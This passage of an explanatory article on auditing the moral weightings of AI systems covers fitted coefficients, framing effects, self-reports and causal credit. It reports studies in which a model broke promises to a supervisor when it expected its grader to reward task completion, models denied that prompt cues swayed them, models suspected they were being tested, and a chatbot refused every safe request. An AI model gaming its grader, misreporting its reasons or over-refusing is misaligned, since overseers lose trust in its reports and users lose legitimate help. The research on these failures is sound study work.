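| Model | β for breaking a promise | β per extra person | 2 more | 4 more | 8 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | −4.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 50% | 98% |
| Erratic | −1.0 | 0.25 | 38% | 50% | 73% |

With four people at stake, each model is equally likely to keep or break a promise, so a promise is worth four people to both. The first model's coefficients are four times as large only because its choices are more consistent. If a model compares weighted totals, with weights w_k, and random noise of typical size τ disturbs the comparison, the fitted coefficient is β_k = w_k/τ. An auditor who sees only choices can't tell large weights from low noise, so a single coefficient doesn't estimate a weight. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels τ and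 estimates the ratio of their weights.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, has the same effect. When the model chooses between two one-letter answers, doubling the temperature halves every coefficient and leaves their ratios unchanged.

The ratio also has units, so "four people per promise" is not comparable with nominal weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because the developer's formula contains a learned score, not a head count. The auditor has to run the developer's scoring model on the same options and use its scores as the second feature. Under equal weights, a breach is acceptable only if it raises the learned score by more than one point. A chatbot whose coefficient for the rule was a fifth of its coefficient for the learned score would accept a breach for any gain above 0.2 points.

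Some models give the same answer every time they are asked the same question. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficients grow, so no values fit best, and repeating the question adds no information. The auditor has to vary the options until the choice changes. If a model keeps a promise when breaking it would help three more people, but breaks it to help four, keeping the promise counts as much as helping between three and four people. This threshold is like a switching weight, except that the auditor finds it by varying the case instead of the formula.

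### When something else looks like a moral priority

Suppose a test always lists the promise-keeping option first, and the model picks the first option 80 per cent of the time regardless of content. The fit will give promise-breaking a coefficient of −ln(0.8/0.2), or about −1.4, although the model has no preference about promises. If the auditor shows every pair in both orders, the coefficient falls to zero.

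The order of the options is easy to balance because it has nothing to do with their content. Other features are tied to the moral content. Breaking a promise usually disappoints someone, so a model that avoids disappointing people will appear to respect promises. To tell these two priorities apart, the auditor needs some cases where an option disappoints people who were never promised anything.

A habit of disagreeing can have the same effect. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment. They asked the models to agree or disagree with statements that some party should act, and with matching statements that it should not. The four smallest models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, rejected 76 per cent of the statements in favour of acting and 77 per cent of those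 against. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with a "should not" statement as support for the action, so measured support rose from 24 to 77 per cent when the wording changed. An auditor who used only one wording would have mistaken what was mostly a tendency to disagree for a moral position.

Someone could reject both statements without contradiction by holding that an action is permissible but not required. Human coders found that view in only one of 198 responses. They also found that the agree-or-disagree format overstated real support by 38 per cent, because it turned hedged answers and refusals into verdicts. The larger commercial models were mostly more stable, but agreement between models still fell from 73 per cent on the positive wording to 59 per cent on the negative one.

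A model may also misjudge a feature that it weighs heavily. The auditor sets Δx, but the model acts on its own reading of the options. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated how models judge features from how heavily they weigh them, using non-moral judgments. They had 21 language models choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and also compare the responses on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual correctness. They then fitted each model's overall choices to its own attribute comparisons.

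The fits predicted about 82 per cent of the choices. Weights from one half of a model's data closely matched those from the other half, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, while the average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.61. When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from different priorities. But agreement was much lower on some very important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2 per cent). On those, models could easily have chosen differently because they disagreed about the facts.

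Cao and colleagues point out that such weights describe a model's behaviour, not its internal computation. Predictive success also doesn't guarantee the right weights. When they gave one model written criteria to follow, its choices agreed more often with a set of reference labels, but its fitted weights moved further from the weights that best predicted those labels.

### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' moral choices about which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. The eight imaginary patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The comparison covered all 28 possible pairs of patients, using choices from 289 people and several language models, each of which was run 30 times.

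The models agreed with people about which two patients had the strongest claims and which two had the weakest, but often disagreed about how to rank the rest. People generally gave age more importance than drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the light drinker over the heavy one, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes.

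Dickerson and colleagues describe this as dominance by a single attribute and compare it to a strict ranking, in which lower-ranked considerations only break ties. But the choices would also fit a fairly even weighted sum. With weights of 0.52 for age and 0.24 each for drinking and health, the younger patient always scores higher, because 0.52 is more than 0.24 + 0.24. Each attribute had only two values, so the test could show that age outweighed the other two together but not by how much. To measure that, an auditor would have to narrow the age gap, say to 50 versus 55, until the choice changed.

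Pairs that differ in only one attribute reveal even less, because they show the direction of a model's preference but not how much weight the model gives it. In a second experiment, GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models agreed with most people that a patient with more dependants should come first if the patients were otherwise identical. When the patients also differed in age and drinking, the same models made different choices from people.

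The models' answers were also far more uniform than the people's. In the second experiment, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of each model's answers. The models' fitted coefficients would therefore be larger, but this would not show that the models had stronger moral priorities. A group of people contains many different sets of weights, and pooling them makes the choices look noisier even if every individual is consistent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rankings may not hold for current models.

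### One sentence can move the result

A fitted weight applies to the wording that the auditor used. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten people, and the groups differed in a trait such as age, wealth or nationality. Every question had a plain version and two versions with a cue, which were identical except for the group the cue favoured. In one type of cue, the user expressed a personal preference for saving that group.

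A cue changed how often the model chose a group by an average of 15.0 percentage points, while repeating the plain questions changed it by 1.1 points. The average shift from a cue was 17.7 points on an existing test of social bias and 12.3 points on a set of everyday dilemmas.

An auditor can convert such a shift into an equivalent number of people. A cue that raises a choice from 50 to 65 per cent adds ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, to the sum inside σ. The erratic model in the first table has a coefficient of 0.25 per person, so the cue affects its choice about as much as two and a half extra people would.

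Testing cues in both directions also reveals differences that the plain question does not. On the life-saving task, in 44.4 per cent of the conditions where the models showed no detectable preference on the plain version, a cue for one group had a significantly stronger effect than the matching cue for the other. A model can therefore have a fitted weight of zero on a trait and still be easier to push in one direction. Of all the significant effects on this task, 17.7 per cent were backfires, in which the cue made the model less likely to choose the group the cue favoured. A formula with a single coefficient for the cue cannot reproduce either pattern.

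Letting the models reason before they answered did not remove the problem. It weakened the effect of emotional appeals and users' preferences, but strengthened the effect of example answers placed in the prompt.

### Checking the method against visible weights

An auditor of an ordinary language model has no true weights to compare the estimates with. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, built small models with visible decision weights and then changed those weights.

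In the main experiment, a network reads descriptions of two community workshops and works out how many people each would serve and whether the organisers have made an ordinary promise, a formal pledge or no commitment to run it. A final step scores each workshop as n + w, where n is the number of people and w is the weight of the commitment. Training produced weights of about 12 for a promise and 24 for a pledge. Ji replaced them with 2.5 and 4.5, so that a promised workshop should lose if the other would serve at least three more people, and a pledged one should lose if the other would serve at least five more.

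The table gives average results over six training runs. A case counts only if the model made the same choice with the workshops in both orders.

| Version | Kept promise, 1–2 more people | Broke promise, 3–6 more | Kept pledge, 1–4 more | Broke pledge, 5–6 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights changed | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Shortcut | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

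The test cases never offered more than six extra people, so comparing the original model's commitments with an uncommitted workshop would show only that a promise and a pledge were each worth more than six people. An auditor could not have told a weight of 12 from one of 24. After the edit, the model's choices flip between two and three extra people for a promise and between four and five for a pledge, which locates both new weights to within one person. Choices can reveal a weight accurately only if the test includes cases on both sides of the point where the choice flips.

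The edited model still kept some pledges it should have broken, although the weight was correct. In all 32 of these wrong answers, the network had used the wrong number of people, sometimes taking a room number from the description. An auditor who fitted weights to the choices would have mistaken these errors for a higher weight on pledges.

The shortcut in the last row makes the model answer "Which option helps more people?" whenever someone asks which option to choose. With this shortcut, the model matches the edited model when the larger group ought to win, but it breaks nearly all the commitments it ought to keep. In an earlier experiment with 12 simpler networks, a similar shortcut raised the share of conflicts in which the model chose the larger group from 0 to 100 per cent without reducing its accuracy on factual questions. An auditor who tested only cases where one option helps far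 more people would think the model had started giving promises less weight, when it had started ignoring them.

These models are tiny, and Ji designed them with a separate weight for each commitment. Ji leaves open whether anyone could find and edit such a priority in an ordinary language model.

### What internal activity can show

Researchers can measure the activity inside a language model, but a part can be active without affecting the answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the prominent neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters as it responded to 54 moral prompts. Software had given each neuron a short description of the text that activates it.

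About 5 per cent of the recorded neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and this share was similar for every group of prompts. Their positions in the list varied more. The most active of them was typically third on trolley problems, compared with ninth on general moral questions and role-playing scenarios.

The 5 per cent is not an effective weight, because a few neurons could determine the verdict, and neurons whose descriptions mention levers or hospitals could be part of a moral calculation. A neuron near the top of the list could also have no effect on the answer. Dasdan and colleagues make this distinction, and say that only an intervention could establish the neurons' causal contribution. A researcher would have to change their activity and see whether the verdict changed, which is an ablation inside the network. The descriptions are also uncertain, because an AI system wrote them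 and the researchers did not check them individually on these prompts.

### Can a model report its own weights?

Asking the model about its priorities would be much simpler, but to test whether its answers are accurate, researchers need a model whose priorities they know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and +100 on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data contained 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

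The researchers used logistic regression to infer each model's weights from new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred weights and the characters' true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and inferred weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported and inferred weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

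The first row supports the method of inferring weights from choices, at least when the auditor knows every relevant feature. The correlations are below 1, perhaps partly because the models had not learned the weights perfectly.

The trained models' reports reflected more than common sense, since reports from models that had not learned the characters' preferences had almost no correlation with the inferred weights (0.10 and −0.01). But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56 per cent. Reports this accurate can suggest which considerations matter, but they cannot confirm a claimed 50/50 balance. Training on accurate reports also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

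A model can learn to choose well without being able to describe its choices accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) later repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new weights with any accuracy. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were negatively correlated with their behaviour.

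In another run of the largest model, its choices already correlated with the true weights at 0.82 early in training, when its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor who saw only the early model's good choices would have had no reason to distrust its reports.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise accurate reports without knowing the true weights. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, they measured how much each part of the trained network contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns were more alike in the models with accurate reports (average similarity 0.34) than in the others (0.08). The evidence so far comes from one narrow task.

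Researchers disagree about what an accurate self-report shows. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones, which suggests that models have some special access to their own workings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that current experiments do not show that models monitor their internal states, and note that the reports in the Macbeth experiment may come from stored self-knowledge. An auditor can use an accurate report either way, but a stored description could become outdated if further training changed the model's behaviour without updating the description.

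Models' reports about individual choices look less dependable. After some of the questions with cues, Blandfort and colleagues asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78 per cent of the trials with significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Some of these denials may have been true, because a cue that shifts the choice rate by 20 points can leave up to 80 per cent of individual choices unchanged. But an auditor who relied on these reports would usually have missed the effect.

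### Following the rule or following the grader

A model may keep promises because training made promise-keeping a priority, or because it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward honesty. If the grader always rewards honesty, the model would make the same choices in either case. An analysis that leaves out the grader's expected approval is then missing a feature whose effect no ordinary set of dilemmas can separate from that of promise-keeping.

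In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model follows its grader or its developer by changing what the model believes about each. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, each doing what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

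The documents have to describe the two parties as wanting conflicting things. In early trials, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models assumed the others wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. With neutral choices of coding style, the method identified the correct party in most comparisons. However, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training of that model, not to the test.

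They then applied the method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The models had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
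| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two columns show that the weight the late model gave to promises depended almost entirely on what it expected the grader to reward. An auditor who saw only the 9 per cent figure might miss this and conclude that the model gave promises a very high weight. A second task, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The exact percentages may partly reflect the documents, which seem to have made the models think more about honesty in general. Both beliefs about the grader reduced promise-breaking in the early version, so the gap between the columns is better evidence than either figure alone.

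The test examines where a model's behaviour comes from, but it does not measure how much weight the model gives a rule relative to a learned score. A model could ignore the grader's wishes completely and still give the rule far less weight than its designer intended.

The researchers used documents rather than describing the grader in the prompt, partly because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models now often suspect they are being tested. This weakens any inference from their behaviour in tests to their priorities in ordinary use.

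## Why can the tests disagree about the same system?

An auditor can run several of these tests correctly on one system and still get results that seem to contradict each other. For example, suppose a system chooses between two options 1,000 times, using the chatbot's formula with nominal weights of 0.5 each. The last three columns show what makes up the chosen option's lead over the other option.

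| Type of case | Number | From the learned score | From the rule | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: neither option breaks the rule, and the learned scores differ by 0.1 | 900 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Conflict: one option scores 0.2 higher but breaks the rule | 80 | −0.10 | +0.50 | 0.40 |
| Agreement: one option scores 0.2 lower and also breaks the rule | 20 | +0.10 | +0.50 | 0.60 |

The system picks the higher-scoring option in every ordinary case and follows the rule in the other 100. The tests from the earlier sections give these results.

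| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the rule | 80 choices change |
| Remove the learned score | About 450 choices change, if a coin toss settles ties |
| Effective weights | 99% for the rule, 1% for the learned score |
| Weight sweep | Nothing changes until the rule weight falls below about 0.17 |
| Correlation with the advantage, if each pair is a GRPO training group | 0.32 for the rule, 0.68 for the learned score |
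| Weights inferred from the choices | A breach counts for at least 0.2 points of learned score |

### Why each result is correct

The removal test counts how many choices change, and most of the choices are ordinary ones that depend only on the learned score. The figure of 450 understates how many depend on it. Without the learned score, the system has no basis for any of the 900 ordinary choices, but it breaks ties by coin toss, and half of the tosses land on the original option. If the program broke ties by taking the first option on the list, the number of changes could be anything from 0 to 900.

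Effective weights measure squared differences in score. A rule difference of 0.5 is ten times as large as a learned difference of 0.05, so it counts a hundred times as much, and 100 such cases outweigh 900 ordinary ones. The order of the options is arbitrary, so the auditor randomises it, which makes the average difference zero. Over the 1,000 cases, the squared weighted differences add up to 25 for the rule and 3.25 for the learned score. The products of the two weighted differences add up to −3, because the terms conflict more often than they agree. The total counts these products twice, so it is 25 + 3.25 − 6 = 22.25, and the rule's share is (25 − 3)/22.25, or 98.9 per cent.

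The sweep measures how precisely the designer had to choose the weight. A conflict case switches at a weight of 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, by the earlier formula. Ordinary choices stay the same as long as the learned score has any weight. The designer could have written 0.2 or 0.9 and got the same 1,000 choices.

Because GRPO gives every pair advantages of +1 and −1, a lead of 0.05 counts as much as a lead of 0.60, and the learned score sets the direction of nine updates out of ten. An auditor who sees only the choices never observes a case where breaking the rule would gain more than 0.2 points, so the data fit any penalty for breaking the rule above 0.2, including the true penalty of 1.

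So the learned score determines most of the choices, while the rule produces most of the variation in score. A designer who asks which one dominates has to specify whether they care about the choices or the variation.

### When both terms favour the same choice

The 20 agreement cases are harder to interpret. The same option still wins by 0.10 if the auditor removes the rule and by 0.50 if the auditor removes the learned score. Neither term is decisive, although either alone would have produced the same choice.

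Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their standard example is a bottle that shatters when two children, Suzy and Billy, hit it with rocks at the same moment. Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither throw passes this test, because each was sufficient to break the bottle and so neither was necessary.

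Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who study neural networks by removing one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. They can find them by removing components together. In an agreement case, removing both terms leaves a tie, so the pair is responsible. But ten terms have 1,023 combinations, and Mueller suggests searching step by step instead of trying them all. He also points out that causes in a network usually add to each other, so each has a measurable effect on the size of the result even if the final outcome stays the same. The same is true of any weighted sum. In an agreement case, removing the rule cuts the lead from 0.60 to 0.10 without changing the choice, so an auditor who records leads as well as choices will see the rule's effect.

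### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual causation, which concerns what caused one particular event, applies the but-for test in a slightly altered situation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the account, using a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. The two older versions let us suppose, within limits, that the arsonist never dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Halpern's newer version lets us hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

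The rule and the learned score in an agreement case have the same structure, so the older versions count each as a cause, and the newer one counts them as a joint cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) traces a related approach through recent work. This approach defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is enough for the outcome. The rule and the score are each enough alone, so both are causes under this definition.

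These verdicts assume that a term can only be present or absent. Suppose instead that each term could have favoured the other option by the same amount. Reversing the rule would change the choice, since 0.10 − 0.50 is negative, but reversing the learned score would not, since 0.50 − 0.10 is positive. Under Halpern's newer version, the rule is then the cause by itself, and the learned score no longer counts.

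The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a similar case discussed by the philosopher David Lewis. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. Changing the major's order would change what the soldiers do, but changing the sergeant's would not, so Lewis concluded that the major's order was the cause. Mueller similarly advises researchers to switch a component on where it is inactive, as well as off where it is active. Deleting the penalties changes none of the agreement choices, but shuffling them between the two options, one of the removal methods described earlier, would change about half.

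The verdict also depends on how the program reaches its choice. Suppose a second system first discards any option that breaks the rule and uses the learned score only if both options remain. It would make the same 1,000 choices, but in its agreement cases the rule determines the choice before the learned score can affect it. Philosophers call this preemption, and compare it to Suzy's rock shattering the bottle before Billy's arrives. All three of Halpern's versions identify Suzy's throw as the cause, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. By the same reasoning, the rule is the sole cause in the system that filters. The two systems can't be told apart from these choices alone, but an engineer could distinguish them by reading the code.

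*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) accepts that verdicts vary with the model of the situation, and argues that this is an advantage because it shifts the debate to which model better describes the world. For an auditor, this means stating what each term could have been instead, and whether the program adds the terms or applies them in order.

### Dividing the credit

A cause can also have a degree of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Halpern define as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends directly on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote matters, so each vote's responsibility is 1/6.

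In an agreement case, the auditor has to remove one term before the choice depends on the other, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The rule has a responsibility of 1 in the conflict cases, as does the learned score in the ordinary ones. This calculation treats a coin toss as a different outcome from a definite choice. The totals are 90 for the rule and 910 for the learned score.

The Shapley value, which averages what a term adds over every order of adding the terms, is another way to divide the credit. Let the value of a set of terms be the number of choices that match the full system's. With no terms, coin tosses match 500. The rule alone matches 550, the learned score alone 920 and both together 1,000. The rule adds 50 matches if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 65. The learned score adds 420 or 450, so its Shapley value is 435. The rule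 therefore gets 13 per cent of the credit. If the auditor instead uses Shapley effects to divide the variance of the score differences, the rule gets 79 per cent, so the auditor still has to decide which quantity to divide.

Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the same method to court cases in which each of several people did enough wrong to cause the harm alone. Courts need to divide responsibility because someone has to pay, but an auditor may not need to. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object that the Shapley value averages over many versions of a model that nobody would use. Here, one of the two figures averaged in the rule's Shapley value comes from comparing a system that follows the rule and otherwise guesses with one that decides everything by coin toss.

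Lewis thought that people have no clear judgments about symmetrical overdetermination, and that this makes it a poor test of any theory of causation. An auditor can similarly report the agreement cases separately, as choices that either term alone would have settled. With 20 such cases in 1,000, dividing them differently between the terms would barely change the results. A different learned score could produce many more such cases.

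### When the learned score has absorbed the rule

Suppose the developer retrains the scoring model on judgments from people who know the rule, and its scores for rule-breaking options fall by 0.4. In the conflict cases, the rule-breaking option used to score 0.2 higher and now scores 0.2 lower. All 100 cases that involve the rule are now agreement cases, and the system makes the same 1,000 choices as before.

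| Measurement | Original scores | Scores that have absorbed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that change without the rule | 80 | 0 |
| Choices that change without the learned score | About 450 | About 450 |
| Effective weight of the rule | 99% | 73% |
| Rule weight below which choices change | 0.17 | None |

An auditor who relied on removal or on a sweep would now conclude that the written rule has no effect. That is true for these choices, but the moral consideration behind the rule still determines 80 of them through the learned score.

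The tests can disagree because they measure different kinds of importance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a variable's marginal importance as what it adds when no other variable is known, and its conditional importance as what it adds when all the others are known. The written rule alone matches 50 more choices than coin tosses do, but adding it to the new learned score matches no more choices than the score does alone. The rule's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 25. *MinShap* (2026) notes that a redundant variable can have a positive Shapley value, so the 25 does not show that the system still needs the rule.

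Removing both terms does not help either, because it leaves no objective. The auditor has to remove the written rule and the part of the learned score that duplicates it. Comparing average scores would underestimate that part. In these cases, options that break the rule score 0.28 lower on average, not 0.4, because they would have scored higher than their alternatives without the absorbed penalty. Comparing pairs of options that differ only in whether they break the rule would give the correct figure. Adding 0.4 back to the learned scores of options that break the rule and deleting the rule then changes 80 choices, as in the original system.

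Verdinelli and Wasserman consider correcting for overlap between variables by dividing a variable's conditional importance by the part of its variation that the other variables cannot predict. In a weighted sum, the result is the square of the variable's weight. For this system, the result is 0.25 for each term, which gives the auditor the nominal weights of 0.5 again.

A reward model can learn a rule that nobody intended to teach it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies preferences from people who have different goals but share an aversion to unsafe behaviour. It proves that if this aversion is strong enough to outweigh any difference in goals, a reward model trained on unlimited data will rank every safe course of action above every unsafe one. The model also learns people's goals, and when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others,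 the learned reward overrated what that group wanted.

Lin and Brown then trained simulated robots on a blend of this learned reward and a new task reward. With equal weights, the robots committed only 5 per cent as many safety violations as robots trained on the task alone, but performed the task only 82 per cent as well as a method with access to the true safety rule. A reward learned from preferences about safety alone reduced violations to 1 per cent with no loss of performance. In the unbalanced data, a high weight on the mixed reward kept the robots safe but made them do well only on tasks that suited the majority. The same weight controlled both the absorbed rule and the majority's tastes, so raising it to improve safety also strengthened those tastes. The preferences were generated by formulas rather than people, and the blend had no separate written rule.

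The learned score may also copy the written rules poorly. The reward model that Mu and colleagues first trained on human safety ratings scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This was the model behind the chatbot that refused every safe request. After the researchers corrected the data, adding the written rules to the learned score still reduced unnecessary refusals by 16 per cent. A written rule that overlaps with the learned score can therefore be worth keeping, particularly if the system may face cases unlike those in the training data.

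In a plain sum, deleting one term leaves the other's scores unchanged, but the remaining parts of a trained network can compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one layer caused another to increase its effect, which raises the question of whether the responsible part is the one that normally does the work or the one that takes over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares ways of disabling a component, such as setting it to zero or to its average, and treats them as different doses of one intervention. An auditor who finds that a model compensates for a removal should check whether a different dose gives the same result.

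### Rare but grave violations

Every count so far gives each choice equal weight. A designer who wrote a rule to prevent deaths would not accept that the 80 choices involving that rule matter less than 450 choices between slightly better and slightly worse wording.

One way to include severity is to add up the losses from each removal. Under the system's own formula, with the original learned scores, removing the rule loses 0.40 in each of 80 cases, or 32 in total. Removing the learned score loses 0.05 in each of about 450 cases, or 22.5. On this measure the rule matters more, although it changes far fewer choices. If a breach is really ten times as bad as the formula assumes, the loss from removing the rule rises to 392. If a breach is less than about three quarters as bad as the formula assumes, the learned score matters more. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, an article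 on how courts should divide damages, prefers the Shapley value to a test of sufficient conditions partly because the Shapley value can take account of how much was lost.

Breaches can also differ in severity, but a yes-or-no penalty treats a white lie and a lie about a lethal dose alike. So does any count of the choices the penalty changes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) instead builds severity into the learned score. People compare two clips of a simulated car and give their reasons, and the most serious reason determines the training label. If either clip shows a crash, lesser reasons such as speed don't affect the label for that comparison, however rare crashes are.

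Effective weights also depend on how often each type of case occurs. If the rule came up a tenth as often, in 8 conflicts and 2 agreements out of 1,000 cases, its effective weight would fall from 99 to 49 per cent. An auditor might then report that the system has the balance its nominal weights suggest, although the system still follows the rule in every conflict. Responsibility depends on the cases in the same way. In the original 1,000 cases, the rule's average responsibility is 0.09 overall but 0.90 in the 100 cases where an option breaks the rule.

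It makes more sense to call a rule against grave harm dominant if it wins when it conflicts with the learned score, and to report separately how often conflicts occur. In this system the rule wins all 80 conflicts. In each one, breaking the rule would gain 0.2 points, so the designer also needs to know how large the gain could become. The auditor may have to construct cases that test the rule, because a random sample can easily miss them. If the rule comes up once in 10,000 choices, a sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case.

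## How can designers check that the stated weighting matches the system's priorities?

The tests can disagree about the same system, so a designer has to decide what the stated weighting means before running any of them. The audit then uses a fixed set of cases to check whether the weighting is accurate in that sense. The example is again the chatbot from the first section, which has a rule against lying and a learned moral score.

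### Turning a weighting into a claim about behaviour

The designer first writes down which violations the system may trade for which benefits. Suppose the chatbot may tell a white lie if the learned score rates it at least 0.4 higher than the best truthful reply, but may never lie about a dose of medicine. If a white lie has a penalty of 1, the first condition requires w_R/w_L = 0.4, which means a rule weight of about 0.29 if the weights add up to one. Under the second condition, the penalty for lying about a dose must outweigh the learned score's full range, so it must be more than 1/0.4, or 2.5. The designer can tell without running any tests that the original formula, with equal weights and one penalty for all lies, fails the first condition because it blocks practically every lie.

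The auditor then selects a random sample of ordinary requests and constructs a set of rare but grave ones. For white lies, the constructed cases should include gains in learned score on both sides of 0.4, such as 0.3 and 0.5, to find where the system's choice changes. The auditor should report results for the two sets separately, since a good average over ordinary requests can hide failures in the grave ones.

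The number of grave cases needed depends on the failure rate designers want to rule out. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 300 cases without a lie rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. These limits apply only to cases generated in the same way as the test cases. If the program calculates the blended objective each time it chooses, a large enough penalty is guaranteed to block any lie the rule classifier recognises, so the cases mainly test whether the classifier recognises lies.

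### Logging, testing and correcting

For each decision, the log should contain every available option, the raw and weighted value of each term, any filter that removed an option, the final choice and the version of each model. An auditor needs the rejected options to recalculate the choice at a different weight. If the developer used the blend as a training reward, the auditor needs the training log and separate tests of the finished model.

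The choice of test follows from the claim.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot never lies about doses | Constructed conflicts | A single lie |
| A white lie needs a gain of 0.4 | Vary the gain and find where the choice changes | The choice changes at 0.1 or 0.8 |
| Both terms account for equal shares of the variation | Effective weights, calculated within each situation | One share far above 50 per cent |
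| The learned score matters in ordinary replies | Remove it and recalculate the choices | Almost no choices change |
| The trained model makes the same trade-offs as its reward | Infer the weights from its choices | A different ratio between the weights |

The designer should set the tolerance before seeing any results. Otherwise the designer can easily pick whichever test gives the preferred answer. For the white lie, the designer might accept any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. An estimate of 0.42 with an uncertainty interval from 0.25 to 0.60 would then be inconclusive, because much of the interval lies outside the accepted range.

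If the system fails, the right correction depends on the cause. A badly chosen weight needs a new value, a learned model that overrates comforting lies needs better data, and a classifier that misses lies needs repair. A designer who wants each term to have a particular share of influence can fit the weights to those shares, though correlations between terms may make them impossible to achieve. In training, the developer can also make one reward conditional on another. After any correction, the auditor should test the system on new cases, because the old ones were used to choose the correction.

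The auditor should repeat the audit after any change to the learned model, the rules, the training data or the users, because the same weights may then have different effects.

A designer whose system passes could say: "In version 3, the chatbot told white lies only for a gain of at least 0.3 in learned score, and it lied about doses in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases of the kind we constructed, with 95 per cent confidence." Passing would not justify calling the system "50/50" or making claims about other versions or kinds of cases. It also would not settle whether a gain of 0.4 is enough to morally justify a white lie.

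### The Munich trajectory planner

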